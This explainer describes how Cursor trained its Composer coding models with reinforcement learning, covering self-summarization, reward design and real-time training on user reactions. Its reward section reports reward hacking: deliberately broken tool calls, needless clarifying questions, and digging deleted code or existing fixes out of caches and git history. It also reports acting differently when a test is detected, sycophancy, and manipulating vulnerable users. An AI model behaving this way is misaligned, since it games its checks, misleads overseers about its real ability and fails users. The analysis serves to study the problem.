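Both scores in the first two columns improve, as Cursor's did, and the loss appears only at 256 attempts. Yue and colleagues saw the curves cross anywhere from tens to hundreds of attempts, so a *K* of 16 is too small to show whether Composer 2 has the same loss. To find out, Cursor would need to compare the model from the start of reinforcement learning with the finished one at several hundred attempts per task. That takes a lot of compute when an attempt can run to hundreds of actions, which may be why Cursor didn't publish the comparison.

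Other research supports Cursor's view better. Yue and colleagues named continued scaling and repeated interaction with an environment as ways past the limit they had found, and Composer 2's training has both. *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (2026) tested repeated interaction by varying the number of attempts and the number of rounds in which an agent could use its tools. The trained agent's lead over the original model widened as the number of attempts grew, the opposite of the result in maths. The paper's explanation is that an agent can combine simple steps into strategies that the original model would not put together, however often it tried.

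Cursor also moved towards harder tasks during training, which may help too, though the evidence is less direct. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) raised pass@256 as well as pass@1 by concentrating on problems at the edge of a model's ability. But a teacher guided the models on those problems, so some of the new solutions came from the teacher and not from reinforcement learning.

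On long tasks, the distinction between new and old solutions becomes less meaningful, because a model can begin to complete work that was practically out of reach without learning any new kind of step. If a task has 200 steps that must all go right, a model that gets each step right 97 per cent of the time finishes the task in about 0.2 per cent of attempts. If training raises the rate per step to 99.5 per cent, the model finishes 37 per cent of the time, and its best-of-16 score, the chance that at least one of 16 attempts succeeds, rises from 4 per cent to nearly 100.

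Cassano thinks reinforcement learning sharpens what continued pretraining has widened, a view closer to the objection than Rush's is. On Sequoia Capital's podcast, he also offered a theory that the training has two phases, though he said nothing backs it up. In this theory, a pretrained model has read both experts and confused students and must guess which of them to imitate. Early in training, it learns to imitate the experts and improves quickly. After that, progress takes far more compute, and the model begins to reason. If he is right, the objection describes the first phase well, but it is still unclear how much the second phase adds.

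Developers using Cursor normally send a request once and work with whatever comes back, so the average matters more to them than which side is right. The debate matters more for what Cursor should do next. If reinforcement learning mostly strengthens abilities the model already has, then the base model and continued pretraining will limit how good future versions of Composer can get. Liu and colleagues found such a limit in a small model from Meta's Llama family, which gained very little from reinforcement learning on maths until they gave it more maths pretraining.

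## How can it learn from tasks longer than its context window?

Composer 2 handles tasks longer than its context window by pausing to summarise its work and continuing from the summary. Cursor trained it to write these summaries by rewarding them along with the rest of a successful attempt. This works fairly well for the limited context, but it helps less with the other difficulty of long tasks, which is working out which of several hundred actions led to success or failure.

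An agent that read less to save space would probably do worse work. In *Training Composer for longer horizons*, which Cursor published two days before releasing Composer 2, Cassano and Rush report that better performance on hard CursorBench tasks is associated with more thinking and more exploration of the codebase. They add that agents' rollouts are growing faster than context windows.

Researchers call the other difficulty credit assignment. On Sequoia Capital's podcast, Cassano compared the final reward to a thumbs up or thumbs down at the end of the work, a signal that becomes harder to interpret as the work gets longer. Suppose a habit like running the tests after each edit raises the chance of success from 50 to 60 per cent. It would take about 200 rollouts with the habit and 200 without for that difference to be twice its standard error. If the habit is one small choice among hundreds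 and raises the chance only to 51 per cent, it would take about 20,000 of each.

### What the usual remedies lose

When the context fills up, most harnesses use compaction, replacing the context with something shorter. Some ask a model to write a summary, while others use a sliding window that drops the oldest text. *MarkovSim* (2026) points out that truncation loses any information in the dropped text. A summary may also omit what the agent needs later.

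Suppose the agent in the online shop reads early on that the payment library expects amounts in cents. A sliding window eventually deletes this fact, however important it is. A summary might keep it, but might also reduce it to "read the payment documentation", which won't help the agent write the payment code 80 actions later.

Dropping old text does limited harm because much of it is tool output that the agent can get again by reopening a file. *The Complexity Trap* (2025) tested a mild version that hides old tool results but keeps the agent's reasoning and actions, and found it as efficient as prompted summaries. Some developers combine dropping text with summarising it. The *LongCat-Flash-Thinking-2601 Technical Report* (2026) describes an agent that summarises its context at 80,000 tokens and sometimes discards the history and starts again.

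Researchers are also trying to store old context as vectors instead of text, but Cassano and Rush say these methods are still much slower. Cursor kept text summaries and trained the model to write better ones.

### Self-summarization step by step

Cursor introduced self-summarization with Composer 1.5. It works in a loop:

1. The model works on the task until its context reaches a fixed length, called the trigger.
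2. The harness inserts a request to summarise the context.
3. The model thinks about what to keep, then writes a condensed version.
4. The model resumes work from the condensed context, which contains the summary and some facts about the session, such as the plan, the remaining tasks and the number of earlier summaries.

The model learns what to keep in its summaries but does not choose when to summarise. According to a reply in the Cursor forum thread *Context keeps summarizing at 10-20% of total context window*, Composer 2.5 has a 200,000-token context window and always summarises before filling it.

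Having the same model write the summary also saves computation. A separate summariser would have to process the whole conversation, but Composer already has the keys and values for every token stored in its KV cache, so it only needs to process the short request and write the summary. Cassano and Rush mention this reuse without explaining it, but the blog post *self summarization and checkpoint mechanism* gives this explanation as the likely one.

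### One reward for the whole chain

During training, a rollout can consist of several segments joined by summaries. Let *h*_k be the full context at the end of segment *k*, *q* the request for a summary, and *m*_k everything the model writes in reply, including its thinking. The model produces the summary with the same policy that produces its actions:

$$m_k \sim \pi_\theta(\,\cdot \mid h_k, q)$$

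The policy-gradient update therefore needs only one more term. For a rollout with *K* segments and advantage *A*, its contribution is

$$A\left[\sum_{k=1}^{K}\sum_{i}\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_{k,i}\mid h_{k,i}) \;+\; \sum_{k=1}^{K-1}\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(m_k\mid h_k,q)\right]$$

The left sum covers the model's ordinary actions, and the right sum covers its summaries. Each segment fits in the context window, so Cursor can train on a rollout far longer than the window without processing it as one sequence.

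Suppose a developer asks the agent to let the shop's customers pay in euros, and the trigger is 80,000 tokens. In the first segment, the agent reads the shop's code and learns that the payment library expects cents. When it reaches the trigger, it writes a 1,000-token summary. In the second segment, it edits 15 files, runs the tests and reaches the trigger again. In the third, it connects the new prices to the payment library and finishes at 50,000 tokens. Not counting the instructions repeated in every segment, the agent has worked through about 208,000 tokens without holding more than 80,000 at once.

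Suppose two of four such rollouts succeed, so each success has an advantage of +0.5 and each failure −0.5. In one of the failures, the first summary left out the detail about cents. In the last segment, the agent therefore passed the price in euros, and the shop charged customers a hundredth of the price. The update rightly discourages that summary, but it equally discourages the agent's careful edits in the second segment and its accurate second summary. In one of the successes, the first summary also omitted the detail, but the agent happened to look it up again. The update reinforces that summary despite the omission.

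Over many groups, summaries that keep the detail should still lead to success more often, so training favours them. The model also learns to use its summaries. Cassano describes this as training it to produce a good summary and to "listen to that summary" at the same time.

### How much did it help?

Cassano and Rush compared self-summarization with a heavily tuned Cursor prompt on hard software tasks from CursorBench. The tuned prompt had thousands of tokens and nearly a dozen sections on what to preserve, and the resulting contexts averaged more than 5,000 tokens. Composer's own prompt was little more than "Please summarize the conversation", and its summaries averaged about 1,000 tokens. Ullah's news report and PaperAgent's *How Cursor’s Composer 2 Leverages Self‑Summarization and RL for Long‑Horizon Tasks* give the same scores for the chart in Cassano and Rush's post.

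| Trigger | Tuned prompt | Self-summarization | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80,000 tokens | 46.7 | 47.9 | 1.2 |
| 40,000 tokens | 44.3 | 47.3 | 3.0 |

Cassano and Rush describe the gain as a 50 per cent reduction in "the error from compaction", a term they do not define. It cannot mean the share of tasks the agent fails, because at 80,000 tokens that fell only from 53.3 to 52.1 per cent. It probably means the points an agent loses by having to compact at all. If *S*_full is the score without compaction, halving the loss means

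$$S_{\text{full}} - S_{\text{self}} = \tfrac{1}{2}\,(S_{\text{full}} - S_{\text{prompt}}) \quad\Rightarrow\quad S_{\text{full}} = 2S_{\text{self}} - S_{\text{prompt}}$$

This gives a score without compaction of 49.1 for the longer trigger and 50.3 for the shorter one. The two scores should be the same, since the trigger has no effect without compaction, but they are close enough to make this reading plausible. The tuned prompt would then have lowered the score by about 2.4 points with the longer trigger and 6.0 with the shorter one, and self-summarization by about 1.2 and 3.0.

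A gain of 1.2 points is small. With 200 tasks, for example, a single run would have a standard error of about 3.5 points, though comparing both methods on the same tasks and repeating the runs would reduce the uncertainty. Cassano and Rush don't give the number of tasks or runs. The stronger result is that halving the trigger lowered the score by only 0.6 points with self-summarization, compared with 2.4 with the tuned prompt. Trained summaries seem to matter more when the agent summarizes more often.

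Some of the advantage may come from their length. At the shorter trigger, a 5,000-token context takes up an eighth of the space and a 1,000-token one takes up a fortieth, which leaves about 11 per cent more room for new work. Composer may also have done better with its own short summaries because it had practised continuing from them, while those from the tuned prompt may have been less familiar. The method is just as useful to a developer either way, but these possibilities make it harder to tell how much better Composer became at choosing what to remember.

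### Doom on a simulated processor

Cassano and Rush also describe one success on a hard problem from Terminal-Bench 2.0, make-doom-for-mips. The agent receives the source code of the video game Doom and a JavaScript program, `vm.js`, that simulates a MIPS processor. It must build a version of the game that runs on the simulator and saves each frame as an image. Several strong models had failed this problem in the benchmark's official results.

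An early research checkpoint of Composer solved it in 170 turns, summarising its work along the way. The summary that Cassano and Rush published condenses more than 100,000 tokens to about 1,000. It explains that the agent had to write its own small C library because the simulator numbers its system calls in an unusual way. It lists the errors the agent had fixed and the location of each important file. It also records that no image had appeared yet, because the game kept ending in the function that handles fatal errors, and suggests how to find the cause.

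If the summary had recorded only that the game compiled, the agent might have stopped there or repeated fixes that had already failed. The summary also records that the agent had rewritten how `vm.js` handles memory, even though the user had supplied that program to run the game. Cassano and Rush do not say whether the final solution kept this change.

The case shows that the model can sometimes finish a long task by working from its own summaries, but Cassano and Rush do not report the number of attempts, so the success rate is unknown. A model that solves a problem 5 per cent of the time has a 56 per cent chance of solving it at least once in 16 attempts. They also did not run the same checkpoint with the tuned prompt, so the success may not be due to self-summarization.

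Cassano makes a larger claim on the podcast, that Cursor pushes a model with a 200,000-token window "to millions of tokens during RL". Two million tokens would take ten segments even if each one filled the window, and a fact from the first segment would have to be kept through nine summaries to reach the last. The fact would get there 63 per cent of the time if each summary kept it 95 per cent of the time, and 91 per cent of the time if each kept it 99 per cent of the time.

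This is less of a problem because the agent's edits stay in the codebase, where it can read them again. However, its reasons for a decision and the approaches it has already ruled out may exist only in the summary. Cassano's statement shows that the model can keep working for millions of tokens, but without a success rate for rollouts of this length, we can't tell how well it works.

### Evidence from outside Cursor

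*CompactionRL* (Li, Hou and colleagues, 2026) tested a similar method on two open models from Zhipu's GLM family. The agent summarises when fewer than 10,240 tokens remain in its context window, and keeps its last two turns word for word. It can summarise up to three times per task. As at Cursor, the final reward applies to both the summaries and the actions.

They first measured how much summaries matter by keeping one agent fixed and changing only the model that wrote its summaries. The agent's score on SWE-bench Verified ranged from 49.0 to 55.5 per cent. They then compared several training methods on 200 tasks from SWE-bench Verified and all of Terminal-Bench 2.0. Every agent in this table used compaction during the test.

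| Training | 30B model, SWE-bench | 30B model, Terminal-Bench | 106B model, SWE-bench | 106B model, Terminal-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 50.5% | 13.5% | 59.8% | 21.3% |
| Reinforcement learning without compaction | 48.2% | 12.4% | 62.5% | 23.6% |
| With compaction, summaries not rewarded | 54.5% | 12.4% | 64.5% | 21.7% |
| CompactionRL | 56.0% | 20.2% | 66.4% | 26.2% |

The bottom two rows differ only in whether training rewards the summaries themselves, and rewarding them added 1.5 to 7.8 points. This is better evidence for Cursor's central idea than Cursor's own comparison, because it separates the effect of learning to write good summaries from that of getting used to reading them. The smaller model's results also support training a model the way it will be used. Ordinary reinforcement learning raised its score without compaction from 47.3 to 52.5 per cent, but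 made it slightly worse at working from summaries.

Training with compaction beat training with a window twice as long. The larger model scored 66.4 per cent with an 80,000-token window and summaries, while a version trained and tested with a 160,000-token window and no summaries scored 64.0 per cent. Zhipu has since used CompactionRL to train the 750-billion-parameter GLM-5.2.

Other results in the paper are less encouraging for Cursor's version. Cursor gives every token in a rollout the same advantage, whereas CompactionRL makes one attempt per task and uses PPO's second network to vary the credit between tokens. It also gives earlier segments less credit the more tokens come after them. Otherwise, the final reward would seem to arrive at the end of every segment. Removing this correction lowered the larger model's SWE-bench score by 3.4 points.

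Li and colleagues also tried SUPO, an earlier method that shares one advantage across all segments, much as Cursor does. It raised the larger model's score by only 2.0 points on SWE-bench and not at all on Terminal-Bench. That run used only about 11,500 rollouts, so the shared advantage might still work at Cursor's larger scale, where more of the noise could average out.

Cursor had already dropped GRPO's division by length, so each token in its update should count equally however many segments a rollout has. This may help here, because almost all of CompactionRL's gain disappeared when Li and colleagues averaged the loss over segments instead of weighting every token equally. Averaging over segments gives a rollout more influence just because it contains more summaries.

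In this study, summaries grew longer and more detailed with training, so the method does not always produce short ones like Composer's. Brevity also has risks. In one failed rollout from a model trained without compaction, the summary described an old database error as current, although the tests had since passed, and the agent kept debugging it.

### Feedback at the faulty step

Better summaries let an agent take more actions, which makes credit assignment harder. Cassano said that long rollouts require "a bunch of tricks" but did not describe them. The *Composer 2 Technical Report* lists making better use of long-term training signals as future work.

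For Composer 2.5, Cursor added targeted textual feedback, which corrects a single faulty message inside a long rollout. Suppose the agent calls a tool that does not exist, gets the error "Tool not found", switches to another tool and eventually completes the task. One bad call among hundreds barely affects the final reward, and if the rollout succeeds, the update reinforces the mistake.

Cursor inserts a short hint into the context just before the faulty message, in this case a reminder that lists the available tools. With the hint, the same model gives a lower probability to the missing tool and a higher one to a valid replacement. Cursor treats these probabilities as the teacher, and the model's probabilities without the hint as the student. It then trains the student to match the teacher on that message only. Cursor does not give a formula, but the usual form for a message with tokens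 *t*₁, *t*₂, … and preceding context *h* is

$$L_{\text{hint}} = \sum_j \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid h, t_{<j}) \,\big\|\, \bar{\pi}(\cdot \mid h, \text{hint}, t_{<j})\big)$$

Here *t*_{<j} means the tokens of the message before token *j*, and the bar means that training treats the teacher as fixed. Suppose the student gives the missing tool a probability of 0.6, a valid tool 0.3 and everything else 0.1, while the teacher gives them 0.05, 0.85 and 0.1. The divergence is about 1.18, and lowering it moves probability from the missing tool to the valid one, so the model learns to choose correctly without the hint. The ordinary reward still applies to the whole rollout.

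This is far more precise than a single final reward because the update targets the faulty message without changing the hundreds of good ones. But a person or program has to find the fault and know what advice would fix it. That is easy when the fault is a missing tool, but much harder when a poor design decision at step 20 causes a failure at step 200. The model must also be able to act on the hint, or the teacher will be no better than the student. Cursor used the method for behaviour ranging from coding style to communication, but has not published a measurement of its effect.

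*RECAP* (Jiang, Brbic and Moor, 2026) uses a closely related method and achieves measurable gains on summaries. The researchers argue that a good summary should let the agent behave as it would with the full history. They let the agent continue from its summary, then calculate the probability the same model would have given each token if it had seen the original context. The full history serves the same purpose as Cursor's hint. A summary earns more reward when the probabilities with the summary are close to those with the full history, and training also moves the agent's later actions towards what it would do with the full history.

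They trained Qwen3.5-4B, a model with 4 billion parameters, and tested it on SWE-bench Verified and on BrowseComp-Plus, a benchmark of difficult research questions.

| Training | Context | BrowseComp-Plus | SWE-bench Verified |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 32K with summaries | 40.7% | 45.8% |
| Final reward only | 32K with summaries | 58.2% | 46.8% |
| RECAP | 32K with summaries | 62.8% | 51.1% |
| Final reward only | 128K without summaries | 63.8% | 55.5% |

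With only a final reward, the agent improved greatly at research but by just one point at fixing software, which again suggests that a shared reward is a weak training signal for long coding tasks. RECAP added 4.3 points at fixing software without extra rollouts. Most of that gain required both of its signals. Rewarding the summaries alone added 1.1 points, and correcting the later actions alone added 0.3.

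Even so, the agent with the longer window and no summaries stayed 4.4 points ahead on software tasks, so RECAP recovered only about half of the performance lost with the smaller window. These results come from a model with less than 0.5% as many parameters as Composer. Cursor has not said whether it uses textual feedback to improve Composer 2.5's summaries.

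## What did the reward encourage, and how did models exploit it?

Cursor rewarded Composer 2 for correct, concise code and for being pleasant to work with, and deducted reward for the effort each attempt took. Composer models learned to raise their reward without doing better work, which researchers call reward hacking. Cursor has described several of these hacks but keeps most of the reward secret.

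### What Cursor has disclosed

According to the *Composer 2 Technical Report*, Cursor rewards correctness, succinctness and good engineering practice. It also adds auxiliary rewards for coding style and communication, and penalizes bad use of the product's tools, such as creating a to-do list and leaving items unfinished.

Cursor has not published the exact reward signal, the weight of each part, or how it grades qualities such as style. Cassano declined to answer when Huang asked about the reward on Sequoia Capital's podcast, but Dzhulgakov did describe common practice. A reward that a program can check, such as whether the code compiles, works best because it needs no human and can be scaled up. For other qualities, a second language model can grade the attempt against written criteria, since judging work is easier than producing it. One model may make mistakes when judging several criteria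 at once, so developers often split them up. Cursor may well do something similar, but Dzhulgakov was speaking generally.

The weights matter because the update compares attempts by their total reward. Suppose correctness is worth 1 and style up to 0.2. A clumsy but correct fix for the online shop then always scores higher than a neat one that leaves the shop's total wrong. If style were worth up to 1.5, the neat but incorrect fix could score higher. When every attempt in a group is correct, even a small weight on style determines which ones score higher.

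Style measures are also easy to game. Jackson and colleagues give the example of a model that splits code into artificially small functions to do well on a complexity metric. Each function looks simple, but the whole program becomes harder to follow.

### The length penalty

Cursor wants quick answers to easy requests and more thought on hard ones, so it includes a penalty for effort in the reward:

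$$C(x) = \frac{(1+kx)^{1-q} - 1}{k(1-q)}$$

The effort *x* is a weighted combination of the number of turns, the number of tool calls, the tokens in the tools' output, and the tokens the model generates for thinking, tool calls and its final message. The constants *k* and *q* set the shape of the curve. Cursor does not publish *k*, *q* or the weights in *x*.

The derivative gives the cost of a little more effort:

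$$C'(x) = \frac{k(1-q)(1+kx)^{-q}}{k(1-q)} = (1+kx)^{-q}$$

When *k* and *q* are positive, each unit of effort adds a smaller penalty than the one before, but always adds some. If *q* were 0, every unit would add the same penalty. For *k* = 1 and *q* = 0.5, the penalty simplifies to 2(√(1 + *x*) − 1). The last column below shows a straight-line penalty that matches it at *x* = 3.

| Effort *x* | Penalty | Cost of one more unit | Straight-line penalty |
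|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | 2 | 0.5 | 2 |
| 99 | 18 | 0.1 | 66 |

Suppose a success earns 1 and Cursor multiplies these penalties by 0.02. A quick fix at *x* = 3 loses 0.04, and a long task at *x* = 99 loses 0.36, leaving 0.64. With the straight line, the long task would lose 1.32, more than the success is worth, so the model would earn more by giving up at once. A less steep line that took 0.36 from the long task would take only about 0.01 from the quick one, so it would do little to discourage wasted effort there.

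The curve therefore penalises extra effort most on easy tasks. Going from 3 units of effort to 8 adds 2 to the penalty, while going from 99 to 104 adds only about 0.5. This matches what users notice, since a developer who wants one line changed minds an extra half-minute much more than one who has asked the agent to reorganise the whole codebase.

The penalty can still discourage long attempts that will probably fail. If the penalty for a long attempt is 0.36, the attempt has a higher expected reward than giving up only if its chance of success is above 36 per cent. Cursor can limit this effect by keeping the penalty small compared with the reward for success, but it has not said how large the penalty is.

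Cursor says the penalty taught the model efficient habits, such as calling several tools in parallel. Because *x* includes turns as well as tool calls, opening `cart.py` and `checkout.py` in the same turn adds two calls but only one turn. The developer also waits less. Cursor has not published a run without the penalty, so we don't know how much the penalty affects speed and accuracy.

### Habits that training produced by accident

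Cursor watched for unexpected behaviour during training and occasionally added a reward to correct it. For example, the model began to leave long chains of reasoning in code comments, and at times the terminal was the only tool it used. The *Composer 2 Technical Report* does not describe the rewards Cursor added in response.

It doesn't explain the causes either, but the length penalty may have contributed to the first habit. Thinking tokens add to *x*, so if tokens in a file edit count for less, moving the reasoning into comments reduces the penalty. Comments also stay in the file, where the model can reread them after a summary has replaced its earlier thoughts. But a page of reasoning above one line of `checkout.py` is a nuisance for the shop's developers.

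Shell commands can search, read and edit files, so the terminal can do most of what the other tools do. Once the model favors the terminal, it uses the other tools in fewer attempts, so training has fewer chances to reinforce them. The model then stops using even tools that have no good equivalent in the terminal, such as semantic search.

Each added reward also gives the model something new to exploit. An agent can avoid the penalty for unfinished to-do items by finishing them, but also by marking them done without doing them or by never making a list. Cursor therefore has good reason to keep monitoring the model after correcting a habit.

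### Training on users' reactions

Simulated training involves no real users, so Cursor also uses what it calls real-time RL, in which the reward comes from how users respond to the model's work.

The method began with Cursor Tab, a smaller model that suggests a developer's next edit. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, give a simplified version of its reward: 0.75 if the user accepts a suggestion, −0.25 if the user rejects it, and 0 if the model shows nothing. If the user would accept with probability *p*, the expected reward for showing the suggestion is

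$$0.75p - 0.25(1-p) = p - 0.25$$

The model therefore gets the most reward by making a suggestion only when the chance of acceptance is above 25 per cent. After this kind of training, Tab made 21 per cent fewer suggestions, and users accepted them at a 28 per cent higher rate. The number of accepted suggestions barely changed (0.79 × 1.28 is about 1.01), so Tab improved mainly by making fewer unwanted suggestions.

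Cursor collects billions of tokens from users' sessions with the current version of Composer and turns the users' reactions into rewards. It then updates the weights, uses CursorBench and other tests to check whether the new version is worse, and releases it if the results are good. The cycle takes about five hours, which keeps the data close to on-policy, meaning it comes from nearly the same weights that Cursor is updating. The new versions go to people who use Auto, the setting in which Cursor picks the model.

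In *Continually improving our agent harness*, Heule and Katz describe two ways Cursor measures users' reactions when it tests changes to its harness. One is the "Keep Rate", the share of the agent's code that remains in the user's codebase after a fixed time. The other uses a language model to read the user's next message for signs of whether the agent did its job. It probably did if the user moves on to another feature, but probably didn't if they paste in an error report. Cursor has not said whether it uses the same two measures as rewards, but it reports similar ones for real-time RL.

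Those results come from an A/B test, which compares two versions on different groups of users. They apply to Composer 1.5, and Jackson and colleagues report no such results for Composer 2.

| Measure, Composer 1.5 | Change |
|---|---|
| Agent's edit stays in the codebase | +2.28% |
| User sends a dissatisfied follow-up | −3.13% |
| Latency (waiting time) | −10.3% |

All three changes are improvements. The shorter wait is the clearest gain, and the other two are small. If 5 per cent of follow-ups had been dissatisfied before and the change is relative, the new version would prevent about one dissatisfied follow-up in every 640. Jackson and colleagues give no starting values, sample sizes or margins of error. A model can also raise the share of edits that users keep by attempting fewer risky ones, much as Tab raised its acceptance rate. The published results don't include the number of edits,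 so readers can't tell whether that happened here.

Real-time RL cannot replace simulated training. Dzhulgakov pointed out on Sequoia Capital's podcast that a simulated task can have many attempts, while a real request gets only one. With no other attempts to compare, a complaint may mean that the model did badly or just that the request was hard. A strange attempt also takes up a real user's time. Cassano added that the model has to be good before real-time RL starts, because nobody gives feedback on a model they don't want to use. The cycle will also have to get longer as agents take on longer tasks, since users will respond less often. Jackson and colleagues expect that feedback to be clearer, because users will judge a finished piece of work instead of a single edit.

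### Two ways to avoid a bad score

Composer learned to exploit the real-time reward in two ways, and in both it escaped a penalty by not attempting the work.

The first exploit involved broken tool calls. Cursor originally discarded any example with an invalid call, presumably because it seemed useless as data. According to Jackson and colleagues, Composer began to make such calls deliberately on tasks it was likely to fail. Suppose the reward is 1 for success and −1 for failure, and the model has a 10 per cent chance of fixing a bug. A real attempt then has an average reward of −0.8, while a broken call brings no reward or penalty.

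The habit grew from examples that Cursor threw away, probably because of how training treats the failures that remain. Each failed attempt lowers the probability of the actions in it, and since the probabilities of all possible actions add up to 1, other actions become more likely. On a task the model nearly always fails, training pushes down almost everything except the broken calls, because the examples containing them were discarded. Cursor fixed the problem by keeping these examples and counting them as failures. Leaving out rollouts that hit the length limit could have had a similar effect in simulated training, and Cursor decided against that too.

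The second hack was to ask unnecessary questions. Part of the reward came from the edits the model made, so it could avoid a penalty for a risky edit by asking the user to clarify the request. In the shop, the agent might ask which file handles discounts when a quick search would find it. Questions are useful when a request is ambiguous, and an agent can also be too eager to edit. But because of a quirk in the reward, which Cursor doesn't describe, the incentive to avoid edits never reversed, and the share of responses with edits fell steeply. Cursor noticed this through monitoring and changed the reward to stabilise the editing rate.

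Tab's reward also gives 0 for doing nothing. This works as intended for Tab, because a developer who gets no suggestion just keeps typing, and it made Tab less intrusive. Composer's users have asked for something, so doing nothing is usually a failure, and giving it 0 would make Composer less useful.

### Finding the answer instead of working it out

Cursor reports that Composer 2.5 found increasingly sophisticated workarounds in its synthetic tasks, such as rebuilding a deleted feature. In one task, it recovered details of a deleted function from a leftover cache file, and in another it reconstructed an outside library's interface from compiled code. A developer might reasonably do the same to recover lost work, but the training reward is supposed to reinforce writing the feature, and real requests for new features don't come with traces of a finished version.

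Cursor caught these cases with monitoring agents. That is encouraging, but it doesn't show how many similar cases the monitors missed, and Cursor gives no count.

The same behaviour affects test scores. In June 2026, Naman Jain reported in *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains* that Composer 2.5's score on SWE-bench Pro, a harder relative of SWE-bench, fell from 74.7 to 54.0 per cent when Cursor removed the later history of each codebase and blocked most internet access. This was the largest drop in the study. Most of it probably came from losing access to existing fixes, because Anthropic's older Opus 4.6 lost less than a point under the same restrictions. Some of it could also reflect the loss of legitimate help, such as online documentation.

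*Coding or Cheating?* (Gui, 2026) argues that models learn this shortcut in training environments that leak the answer. Gui tested coding models in an environment that could not leak the answer, and nearly all of them still looked for it, mostly on the hardest problems. They searched the project's history first, then the files where Git (the version control software) stores old versions, and finally the rest of the machine. This result fits the idea that models learned the habit in training, but it doesn't link the habit to any particular environment.

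Cawley (2026), in *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, covers a report that the newest OpenAI and Anthropic models are far less likely to cheat on complex tasks, so the problem may be easing at those companies. The finding is not about Composer.

Cassano said on Sequoia Capital's podcast that Composer can also sometimes recognise a simulated environment and try tricks there, but he gave no example and no figure for how often this happens. One of Jain's cases shows how an agent can pick up clues. The agent was asked to fix a 2019 bug in jq, a program for handling data files, without being told it was in a test. It tried to reproduce the bug, but the test machine had a newer copy of jq in which the bug was already fixed. The agent inferred that someone had solved the problem and went looking for the solution.

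If a model behaves differently in simulation, it spends some of its training learning tricks that are useless in the product, and its scores predict less reliably how well it will work for users. Cursor can remove individual clues that the model is in a simulation by making the environments more realistic, but Jain expects models to adapt in subtler ways that blocking access to the history and the internet won't prevent.

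### Do real users expose cheating?

Jackson and colleagues accept that real-time RL gives a model more to exploit, since any step from collecting data to calculating the reward can have a flaw. They argue that it also makes cheating harder to get away with. In simulation, a model that cheats gets a higher score. Real users still have a problem to solve, so they complain or undo the change, and each attempted hack "essentially becomes a bug report" for Cursor.

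This is partly right. An agent that edits the shop's test to accept the wrong total might earn an automatic reward, but the shop's owner would eventually notice the error. Users also react to things that no test measures, such as a confusing explanation or a change they didn't ask for.

But the argument depends on the assumption that the reward "truly captures what users want", which is the point in dispute. The reward favoured both the broken calls and the needless questions even though real users were involved, and Cursor had to find and fix the flaws.

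Users also give feedback early, usually within an hour of Composer suggesting an edit. But the developer may take two weeks to find a bug that appears only when a customer combines a discount code with a gift card. If Cursor releases a new version every five hours, it could release more than 60 in that time, all trained on data that counted the edit as a success.

Developers also keep code for reasons other than its quality. A commenter on Hacker News, a forum popular with programmers, suggested that users sometimes accept an edit because correcting it would be more work. Training would then favour code that is just good enough to leave alone. This is a guess about Composer's users, but research on other coding agents is consistent with it. *AI builds, We Analyze* (2026) examined agents' changes to build files, which control how a program is put together. Developers merged most of the changes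 quickly and with little editing, although some contained passwords written into the code or insecure web addresses.

The harm may also appear late. *Comparing AI Coding Agents* (2026) cites a study by He and colleagues in which developers who adopted Cursor worked faster for about two months and then returned to their earlier pace, while code complexity and warnings from code-checking software kept increasing. The study covers Cursor as a whole, so it can't show what Composer contributed, but it does show why a high acceptance rate in the first hour is weak evidence of good code.

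Waiting longer before measuring would help but would slow the training cycle, and code survival is hard to interpret. *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code* (2026) concludes that the result depends on how researchers measure survival. If a developer renames a variable throughout a file, a line-by-line count may treat sound code as deleted. A badly written function can last for years because developers are afraid to change it.

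Rewarding a model for user approval can also encourage it to agree with people who are wrong. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to ChatGPT that flattered users and agreed with them too readily, a tendency known as sycophancy. The following month, the company said the update had included a new reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Although such ratings can be useful, the company believed that they and other changes had together weakened the main reward, which had kept sycophancy in check.

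*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) shows mathematically that sycophancy grows when sycophantic answers are more common among a model's highly rewarded answers than among its answers in general. Suppose a developer wrongly blames the sales tax for the shop's discount bug. If 20 per cent of the model's answers agree, but 40 per cent of the highly rewarded ones do, training will make agreement more common.

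An average reward can hide harm to a small group of users. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams and Carroll (2024) trained models on ratings from simulated users. Even when only 2 per cent of those users were open to manipulation, the models learned to identify and manipulate them while treating everyone else properly. Because the users were simulated and the tasks were not Cursor's, the study shows that this can happen but doesn't establish how likely it is with Composer. Cursor also has a firmer check than chatbot ratings, since a developer's code has to run. Still, a small rise in the average share of edits kept would not rule out a problem confined to a few users, such as beginners who accept whatever the agent writes.

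Cursor has some protection because it doesn't rely on user reactions alone. Simulated tasks can test for bugs that users overlook, users can object to problems the tests don't cover, and each new version has to pass Cursor's own tests before release. How well this works depends on the balance between simulated training and real-time RL. For now, Dzhulgakov calls real-time RL "the cherry on top" of the simulated training. Cassano hopes it will eventually play a much larger role, which would make the flaws in user approval matter more.

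## How was training kept stable across distant clusters?

During reinforcement learning, Cursor updated one copy of the model in a single training cluster while another copy generated rollouts in clusters in the United States and Europe. Training stays stable only if the two copies behave almost identically. They differ because the training copy keeps changing while a rollout is running, and because the copies run on different software, which rounds numbers differently.

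### Why generation and training overlap

The simplest schedule alternates between generating rollouts and training on them. The training hardware waits while the model generates a batch, then the generating hardware waits while the trainer updates the weights. Dzhulgakov said on Sequoia Capital's podcast that this leaves half the capacity idle. Slow rollouts add to the idle time. If 99 agents finish in ten minutes and the hundredth needs forty, nearly all the generating hardware sits idle for half an hour.

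Cursor therefore ran both jobs all the time. Finished rollouts go to the trainer as they arrive, and new rollouts start from the latest weights available. The drawback is that rollouts become off-policy, because the weights have changed by the time the trainer uses them. If a rollout takes *t*_gen and a training step takes *t*_train, the first action can be out of date by as many as

$$g_{\max} = \left\lceil \frac{t_{\text{gen}}}{t_{\text{train}}} \right\rceil \text{ steps}$$

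Composer 2's training steps took 5 to 15 minutes. With 10-minute steps, an hour-long rollout begins with weights six versions older than the ones it helps update.

A little staleness does limited harm. Dzhulgakov guessed that it reduces learning by a few per cent, which the extra use of the hardware more than makes up for. With a lot of staleness, the update corrects behavior the model no longer shows, and training can become unstable.

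### New weights in the middle of a rollout

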